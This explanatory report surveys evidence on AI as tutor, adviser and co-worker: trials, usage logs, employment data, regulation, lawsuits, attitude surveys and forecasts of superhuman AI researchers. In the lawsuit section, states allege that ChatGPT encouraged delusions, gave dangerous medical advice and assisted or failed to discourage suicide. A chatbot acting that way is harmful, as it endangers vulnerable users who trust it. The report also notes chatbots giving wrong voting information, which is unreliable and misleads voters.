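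Current models already tutor well when somebody makes sure the tutoring happens. *StudentBench (2026)* randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before a test based on the GRE, an American postgraduate admissions exam, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. In a British trial summarised in Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, human tutors checked each AI message before it was sent and approved 76% with little or no editing. Pupils who got this supervised help solved 66% of problems on the next, harder topic, compared with 61% for those with a human tutor alone.

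The best evidence that arrangement matters comes from a trial in which every student used the same AI tutor. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes how nearly 800 Taiwanese school students learned programming with a tutor that withheld answers. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate program chose each problem based on how the student was doing, and these students did better in the final exam. Angel Chung, who developed the system, points out that students often don't know what to ask, so a tutor that waits for questions will miss much of what they need.

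None of these trials compared an old model with a new one in the same classroom. In Google's Sierra Leone trial, Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced 2.5 Pro for the last three weeks, but every class using Gemini changed models on the same day, so the trial can't show whether the newer model taught any better.

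## Records of use, employment and regulation

Most people who learn from a chatbot or confide in one have never taken part in a trial, but the company that runs it keeps a log of their use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish statistics from their logs, which cover far more people than any experiment and show what people choose to use AI for. Logs, employment figures, regulators' decisions and lawsuits all record what happened outside the laboratory, though they rarely separate the effects of AI from those of other causes.

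### What people ask for

OpenAI's Signals programme classifies a million ChatGPT messages a month from adults with personal accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* give these shares for September 2026:

| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 28.1% |
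| Writing | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 4.6% |
| Self-expression, other and unclear | about 17% |

Work accounted for 32.2% of the ChatGPT messages, down from 51.6% in July 2024. The number of work messages still rose if total messages grew by more than 60%, and weekly users alone grew by about 70% in roughly the last year, from 700 million to 1.2 billion. Mikolaj's *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?* reports that the work share ranges from 24.7% on the free plan to 68.1% on the most expensive personal plan.

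Anthropic's Economic Index counts whole conversations with Claude rather than individual messages. In May 2026, 43% of conversations concerned work, 16% coursework and 40% personal matters, according to THD's *La Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays pour l’utilisation de Claude*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports that the personal share rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice.

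Claude's coursework conversations produced a document or report 21% of the time and an explanation 20% of the time. Students who ask for an explanation are using Claude as a tutor, but those who ask for a report may be having it write their assignments. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT users, about a tenth of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. The share of use for learning also varies a lot by place and season. In Tunisia, coursework rose from 43% of Claude conversations in April to 52% in May, perhaps because of exams.

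Advice is harder to count because almost any answer can serve as advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a million conversations, people asked for a view on what to do next, such as whether to take a job. The June index used a different classifier, which labelled 11% of conversations as producing guidance. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that Americans at work use ChatGPT most for making decisions, in about one request in five. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes patients who enter their symptoms to decide whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care.

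ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9% of the messages in OpenAI's 2025 study were about relationships or personal reflection. But OpenAI also estimated that year that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, which Platformer put at 1.2 million people. Neither figure includes apps built for companionship, such as Character.AI.

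The amount of use may be a poor sign of harm. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,192 Claude users in which time spent with Claude was almost unrelated to well-being. Users who felt in control of their use tended to be more satisfied with their lives, while those who felt resigned to AI tended to be less satisfied. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI, by contrast, the people who used it most ended up lonelier. Both findings are correlations, and the two groups of users probably differed in many ways.

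### How a program sorts a million messages

A language model classifies each message, following instructions that OpenAI has published, and no employee reads the messages. To decide whether a message is work-related, the model is given the user's last message and the conversation before it, and outputs 1 or 0. OpenAI gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a non-work message, though a pharmacist might well ask the second question at work.

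Another classifier picks one of 23 detailed labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. A third sorts messages by intent into asking, doing and expressing. Asking means the user wants information or advice, and doing means the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. Expressing covers everything else, so it would include both "thanks, that worked" and an account of a bereavement. Mikolaj calculates that 29% of Slovak messages in September 2026 counted as expressing, but much of that could be small talk.

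The results also depend on whether messages or conversations are counted. Signals puts information-seeking at 18.3% of messages in June 2025, while OpenAI's 2025 study put it at 24% by mid-2025. Both used the same classifier instructions. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, but Search Engine Journal notes that the study took only one message from each conversation. If one person looks up a fact with a single message and another discusses a break-up in 19, information-seeking makes up half of the conversations but only 5% of the messages.

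### Assisting or taking over

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how much of the work the user hands over to Claude. It calls a conversation augmentation if the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback, and automation if Claude does the task with little input. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude's website, but by November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

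Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate far more. Anthropic classed 77% of their use as automation in September 2025. The boundary is debatable, because a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as automating, even though they are still directing the work.

The June report compares how people produce blog posts with different Anthropic products. In the ordinary chat or Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a programming agent, the median session has one human prompt. People also give Claude Code more autonomy when the products run the same model. Their willingness to delegate therefore depends on the product as well as the model's ability, and a new product could cause a sudden rise in delegation without any new ability.

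ChatGPT use shows a similar split between work and private life. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* classifies 49% of 2025 messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Among work messages, doing accounts for 56%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it.

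Delegating work to AI also creates work for people. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August 2026 agents directed by Anthropic employees were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

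### What one company's logs leave out

OpenAI leaves out business accounts, its programming agent Codex, people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of training, and everyone under 18. For AI tutors, the most serious omission is people under 18, because they include nearly all school pupils.

Business accounts provide the record for AI co-workers. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* reports that Codex produced 64% of the combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT among OpenAI's business customers in June 2026. Long agent tasks use many tokens, so Codex's share of users or tasks may be much smaller. Still, technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts, perhaps partly because programmers have moved to agents that the figures exclude.

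Anthropic's logs cover a smaller and less typical group of users. From July to September 2026, Claude had 6.8% of traffic to the largest AI assistants, while ChatGPT had 81.4% (*ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов*, 2026). Women were 12% of the Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their use, whereas 51.8% of the ChatGPT messages that OpenAI could classify by the sender's first name came from people with typically feminine names. In India, Claude's second-largest market, 45% of tasks belonged to software occupations (The Indian Express, *India is the No. 2 market for Claude*, 2026).

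Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* describes an outside sample of 41,961 conversations from Americans who agreed to share their ChatGPT history. Images and visual design were the largest category, at 17.6% of conversations, about twice the share of media requests in OpenAI's worldwide figures. The panel was made up of volunteers and used different categories from OpenAI's, so the difference doesn't show that either set of figures is wrong.

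Logs also stop at the end of the conversation. They can show that someone asked whether to quit a job, but not whether they quit or were glad they did.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

To identify which jobs AI could affect, economists who study employment usually break an occupation into tasks and estimate its exposure, the share of those tasks that AI can do. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, a language model could in theory do 12, and people use Claude for five, according to Anthropic's logs. The job's theoretical exposure is 60% and its observed exposure is 25%. When Anthropic asked workers what share of their tasks AI could do alone, their answers generally fell between the two measures.

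Neither measure records who does the task. Chin and Richmond (2026) found in *Work at the Frontier* that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation. If a marketer uses ChatGPT to repair a website, the measured exposure of web developers rises even though no web developer used AI. This could mean less work for web developers, or the website might otherwise have stayed broken.

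The Stanford paper *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find a general loss of jobs.

A relative gap of this size can arise in several ways. If two groups start out equal, each of these invented changes puts the exposed group 19% behind:

| Change in exposed jobs | Change in other jobs |
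|---|---|
| −19% | 0% |
| −10% | +11% |
| 0% | +23% |

A school-leaver choosing a career would want to know whether young people have lost jobs in exposed occupations, as in the first case, or have only missed out on growth elsewhere, as in the last.

The Banque de France found a similar pattern in its October 2026 study, *Generative AI*, which reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone, so an early effect of AI ought to appear in hiring, but any other slowdown would also appear there first.

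Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' November 2026 article *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, a decline that AI can hardly explain.

The timing makes the causes hard to separate. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year when interest rates rose sharply and many technology companies stopped hiring after a pandemic boom. Many exposed jobs are in software. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American employment, so a slump in software could easily look like an effect of AI. Employers might also be moving junior work abroad, or cutting hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not it can do it now.

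The three findings can all be true, since AI could have a modest effect in a few occupations within a wider fall in youth hiring. Better evidence would come from comparing young and older workers in the same occupation and firm, before and after the firm adopted AI. Anthropic's hiring shows what a direct effect might look like. Business Today reports that junior hiring for technical jobs there dropped from 27% to 9%, while engineers gave most entry-level tasks to AI. Anthropic sells AI and uses it more heavily than most companies, so it is a poor guide to the average employer. But if other employers also cut junior hiring, they may later have too few people with enough experience to check an agent's work.

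### More ideas than anyone can test

In *AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and respondents said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. That figure is best read as an impression, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were also sure that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

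About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, so their backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises those numbers to 15 and nine, the backlog grows by six a month. They would have 50% more ideas but test only one more a month. The extra ideas could still help if the scientists, or the AI, can tell which ones are worth testing.

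Records of use suggest that AI helps unevenly across the stages of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) covers a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. Scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. They gather much of their data in a laboratory or in the field, which a model that reads and writes text can't do for them.

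### A good record and a closed freeway

Better performance doesn't give an AI system the right to fill a role. Waymo's driverless cars differ from chatbots, but they show how permission works when a public authority controls it. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

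On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

The ban doesn't contradict the average, because a car can be much safer than people over millions of ordinary miles and still mishandle a rare situation that a learner driver would understand, such as a police officer blocking the road. Regulators also have to consider what would happen if workers were standing behind the barrier next time. The state can punish a human driver who makes a mistake, but cars that run the same software may all make the same one.

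California withdrew only part of Waymo's permission to operate, and a week later the company's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo is also clearly responsible for fixing the problems. It had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, according to Carscoops, though one still had no fix. An authority that can limit permission to certain roads has more choice than one that can only approve or ban. An education ministry could treat AI tutors similarly, for example by allowing them to set exercises but not to grade exams.

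### An adviser that nobody licensed

Users gave ChatGPT the roles of counsellor and doctor by asking it for help, and no authority approved it for either. The question of who is liable has therefore gone to the courts after harm occurred.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

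When Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI over his death in an earlier private case, the company called the death a tragedy, denied causing it and put part of the responsibility on him. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI pointed to risk factors from long before he used ChatGPT and to terms that forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. A human therapist could hardly offer a similar defence if a suicidal patient broke the rules of the practice, but a therapist has accepted that role, and OpenAI can argue that it never did. The states' claim about how OpenAI presented its product matters to that argument, because a company that advertises something as safe for a purpose has partly accepted responsibility for it.

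Legislators can also set limits in advance, and Axios reports that some states have banned apps from making therapeutic decisions. Such laws can more easily control what companies offer than how people use a general chatbot. ITPro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned users not to treat ChatGPT as a therapist because their conversations have no legal confidentiality.

### Wrong answers about voting

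Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Someone who asks where to vote, when to go and what identification to bring needs three correct answers. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all three is 64% at the average error rate and 30% when one answer in three is wrong. Election offices publish the answers, so to do better the models need to find the current page and notice when a rule has changed, which doesn't require a new ability.

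Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

Those replies were voluntary. A nonprofit chose the questions and published the errors, but it had no power to stop a chatbot from answering. When an election office prints the wrong closing time, its officials must correct it and explain themselves. A voter sent to the wrong place by a chatbot can complain to the company, but by then the polls will have closed.

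## Surveys and forecasts of the next few years

An AI tutor that teaches well still needs pupils who will take instruction from it. What people accept from an AI depends partly on what they expect of anyone in the same role, and they expect different things of a teacher, a boss and a friend. Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues describe four kinds of expectation, which they call relational norms. Care means helping someone without expecting anything in return. Transaction means a fair exchange in which each side keeps track of what it gives and receives. Hierarchy means that one side has authority over the other, and mating covers sex and romance.

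### Teachers, bosses, friends and partners

Each relationship combines these norms differently. In an American survey, people expected siblings to show each other a lot of care, with little exchange or authority and no romance. They expected less care but more exchange and authority between a boss and an employee. According to Earp and colleagues, close friends owe each other care and usually avoid keeping track of favors, while romantic partners owe each other even more care and, in egalitarian societies, have roughly equal authority.

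These mixtures predicted how a different group of people would judge particular acts. Refusing a reasonable order seemed worse to them in a strongly hierarchical relationship, such as between boss and employee, and ignoring someone's emotional needs seemed worse between friends.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years. Some rated relationships between two people, and others rated the same relationships between a person and a superintelligent AI. The second group often rejected care and romance in relationships where the first group endorsed them. They also wanted the person to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the AI was the teacher and the person was the student. But some norms were the same for both groups. For example, they found romance between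 teacher and student equally unacceptable.

The result on authority could be an obstacle for AI tutors, because much of a teacher's job is getting pupils to do things they would rather not do. In the Sierra Leone trial, human teachers kept that authority and decided when the class used Gemini. In Tennessee, pupils mostly decided for themselves whether to consult Khanmigo, and few used it much.

The result on care is harder to reconcile with what people do, since companion apps already have tens of millions of users. Someone may disapprove of AI friendship in a survey and still talk to a chatbot when upset. The respondents were also all American and were judging an imagined AI, and Earp and colleagues expect norms for AI to vary between cultures, as norms for people do. Paid companion apps also conflict with the norm that friends don't keep track of what they owe each other, because the company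 charges users every month.

### Roles that nobody assigned

A conversation can also wrongly convince users that a chatbot has the abilities a role requires, and so lead them to give it that role. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini call this a social misattribution in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*.

Their example is Mr X, a respected teacher who teaches about insects and is assigned a course on the history of music by his school. He plays the clarinet and has read a few books over the summer, but he doesn't know the subject. He sounds confident, and his vague answers seem credible. His students know that he is a good teacher and a keen musician, so they take him for an expert. They help create this impression with every question they ask and every answer they accept.

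Some philosophers have suggested that users should think of a chatbot as playing a character, so they don't mistake it for a person. Ferrario and colleagues think this makes misattribution more likely, because people assign roles by playing along. They recommend telling users more about what a system can do, technically and socially, and adding deliberate friction to the design. For instance, a chatbot might require a user to confirm something before it continues with medical advice.

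This philosophical argument doesn't measure how often people make the mistake. Better models would also correct some of the mistakes, just as Mr X could eventually learn music history. But a role can have requirements that greater ability can't meet. However well a chatbot counsels someone, the conversation doesn't become legally confidential, and no professional body can remove the chatbot from a register for misconduct. A user who assumes these protections has misunderstood the chatbot's role.

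Social AI may also affect people who never chose to use it. In *Futuring Social Assemblages*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with 24 online graduate students and showed some of them storyboards of future social AI. The students feared that it would make friendships less authentic. They also worried about the privacy of recipients, such as someone who answers a personal email without knowing that an AI wrote it. The group was small and mostly technical, so the study is better at identifying possible objections than at showing how common they are.

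### What the polls asked

National polls have much larger samples but ask much broader questions. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

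*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

These answers are a poor guide to whether people will accept AI in a particular role. A parent can think that AI is developing too fast and still want help with their child's algebra. Quinnipiac's 73% includes both people who are mildly uneasy and people who are terrified. Worry doesn't seem to have held back use much, since ChatGPT has kept gaining users quickly. The polls may be a better guide to what governments will permit, because elected politicians have to consider voters who want AI to slow down, whether or not those voters use it themselves.

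### The November forecasts

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group later moved its forecast to some years after 2027, but returned to the original date in November 2026.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI will reach two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The second milestone is AI that beats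 top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters put the chance of this before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, dividing the doubled pace by the 1.2-fold speedup that METR's figures imply would have happened without AI. In Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, a figure that high by November had less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate was rough, though, and the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.1 across the range METR considered plausible.

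Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
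| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement deserves less weight because the estimates rely heavily on evidence about one company. The earliest date comes from the rare model runs that predicted such a large speed-up. If METR's estimate is too high, those are the wrong runs to use. The predicted date moved later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

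Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the companies were already describing the same acceleration.

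Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that these forecasters belong to a small community, and that even within it most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. METR's Cotra, among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### A broader panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a wider group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events). In the panel's latest figures, cited in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

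These figures came out before METR's report, and they can't be compared directly with the AI Futures dates, because an expert could expect very capable AI in 2028 and still think a catastrophe unlikely. But anyone who saw even a 35% chance that AI would beat all experts before 2028 would need to be very confident in the safeguards to put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

The panel's first results, from November 2025, are more relevant to social roles because they concern the use of AI. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%. These changes would be large, but much smaller than the automation of all white-collar work.

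### Will the feedback loop speed up?

The November forecasts depend on a loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and doubles the speed of research. The next would take nine months if it needs 1.5 times as much work, or 18 months if it needs three times as much.

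| Extra work for each improvement | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The article also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who takes the opposite view. He says that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics in that persistence can turn up many discoveries people have missed.

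The comparison is imperfect because a model can check a proof by reasoning, but testing an idea for training a better model usually requires an experiment, which takes time and chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, Lifland and colleagues have attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

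Tadepalli's main objection is to the inference from progress in AI research to progress in other fields. METR's report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that an AI that excels at this research could quickly build one that excels at law or teaching. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI lacks data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. For example, a tutoring company has to wait until next spring to find out whether pupils taught with a new method still remember fractions then.

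### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader case for slow change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. It distinguishes between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption, each of which has its own pace. A laboratory might make a model much better at mathematics in a month. A company may then need a year to turn it into a dependable tutor, and schools may need ten years to change their timetables, exams and teacher training around it.

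Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers insist on evidence. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

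The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that AI is already spreading unusually fast because people can use a chatbot without waiting for their institutions. ChatGPT's growth supports this for advice and companionship, where people can decide for themselves. The project's scenario also depends less on adoption than it first appears, because an AI company can use AI systems as researchers without the agreement of schools, hospitals or customers. If those systems quickly build something far more capable, the history of electric motors may be a poor guide.

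Narayanan and Kapoor answer that conditions outside the laboratory also limit progress inside it. Much useful knowledge is tacit or comes only from real use. Developers of driverless cars, for example, needed years on the road to collect it. The slow growth in reliability that Naam found in company data fits this view.

In November 2025, proponents of both views published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong general intelligence existed, and that such a system wouldn't be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. So they mainly disagree about whether and when it will arrive. Unless the November forecasts are right, the two views have much the same implications for a school over the next few years.

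### Who has been right so far?

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts that allowed six to 18 months for developments the leaders expected within six would have been quite accurate. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated the pace of progress.

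This is a reason to take fast forecasts seriously, but it covers a single period in which progress sped up. People who always predict rapid progress will seem accurate in such a period, whatever their reasons. Predicting test scores well also doesn't establish what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it, so a new record on a benchmark wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

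In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that figure to 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the group's November estimate put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because they measure different things, but the speed-up counts for much more in the forecasts for 2027.

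The group's forecast dates have also changed a lot. The table gives median forecasts from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the November update.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

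The table exaggerates the final change because its last row is for a superhuman AI researcher, while the earlier rows mostly concern more general AI, which should come later. Even so, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a few months. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a school writing a five-year plan can't treat either date as settled.

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 went out of date even faster. She had given a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours, but after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The new model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

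She also gave a reason horizons might start to grow faster. A one-hour repair is hard to divide between people, but a project of several months is often a collection of smaller jobs. Agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up, although someone still has to understand how the parts fit together.

Nobody can yet say how wrong the January forecast was, because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Cotra also made a forecast that is easier to check, giving a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. By early December this had not happened, and OpenAI's researchers were still supplying most of the central ideas for new models.

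Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, and in its February survey the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report differs greatly from the summary. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but it seems less likely to keep holding than it did in 2025.

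### From an ability to a role

A forecast about ability leads to a forecast about a social role only with further premises. For AI tutors to take over much of a school's maths teaching by 2029, for example, all of these would have to be true:

1. Models can do the teaching.
2. They do it reliably enough, all year and with every kind of pupil.
3. The school can afford them, including the cost of supervision.
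4. The law and the school allow it.
5. Pupils, parents and teachers accept it.

Suppose someone is 90% sure of the first premise and gives each of the other four a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 22%. Raising the first figure to 100% increases the result to only about 24%, so even a perfect forecast of ability would barely change it.

The forecasts cover different parts of this chain.

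| Forecast | Ability | Reliability | Cost | Permission | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Forecast | Part of the definition | Partly covered | Assumed | Only by the AI company |
| AI that beats experts at nearly everything (Lifland and colleagues) | Forecast | Partly covered | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 (Planned Obsolescence) | Forecast | 50% success only | Left open | Left open | Left open |
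| Work hours and daily companionship in 2030 (expert panel) | Combined | Combined | Combined | Combined | Combined |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Gradual progress | Slow | Partly covered | Slow | Slow |

Sentinel's date for superhuman AI is also a forecast of ability. The expert panel forecasts use directly, so its numbers already include every premise, but readers can't tell from them which premise is limiting use. People may also use an AI that isn't good at the job. For example, they can use a companion every day without becoming less lonely.

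The premises aren't independent. A more capable model may also be more reliable, and a ministry may permit it after seeing good results. But greater capability can make permission harder to get, for example if companion apps become so engaging that legislators restrict them. A role can also change even if some of the five premises are false. Pupils can use a chatbot as a tutor at home without asking the school, and people already treat ChatGPT as a counsellor although no authority has approved it.

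AI research faces the fewest obstacles to adopting AI, because the same company builds the AI, pays for it, decides whether to use it and can measure much of the result. A school has to find a supplier, secure a budget, and get the agreement of a ministry and several hundred families. It would still have to do all of this if a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027.
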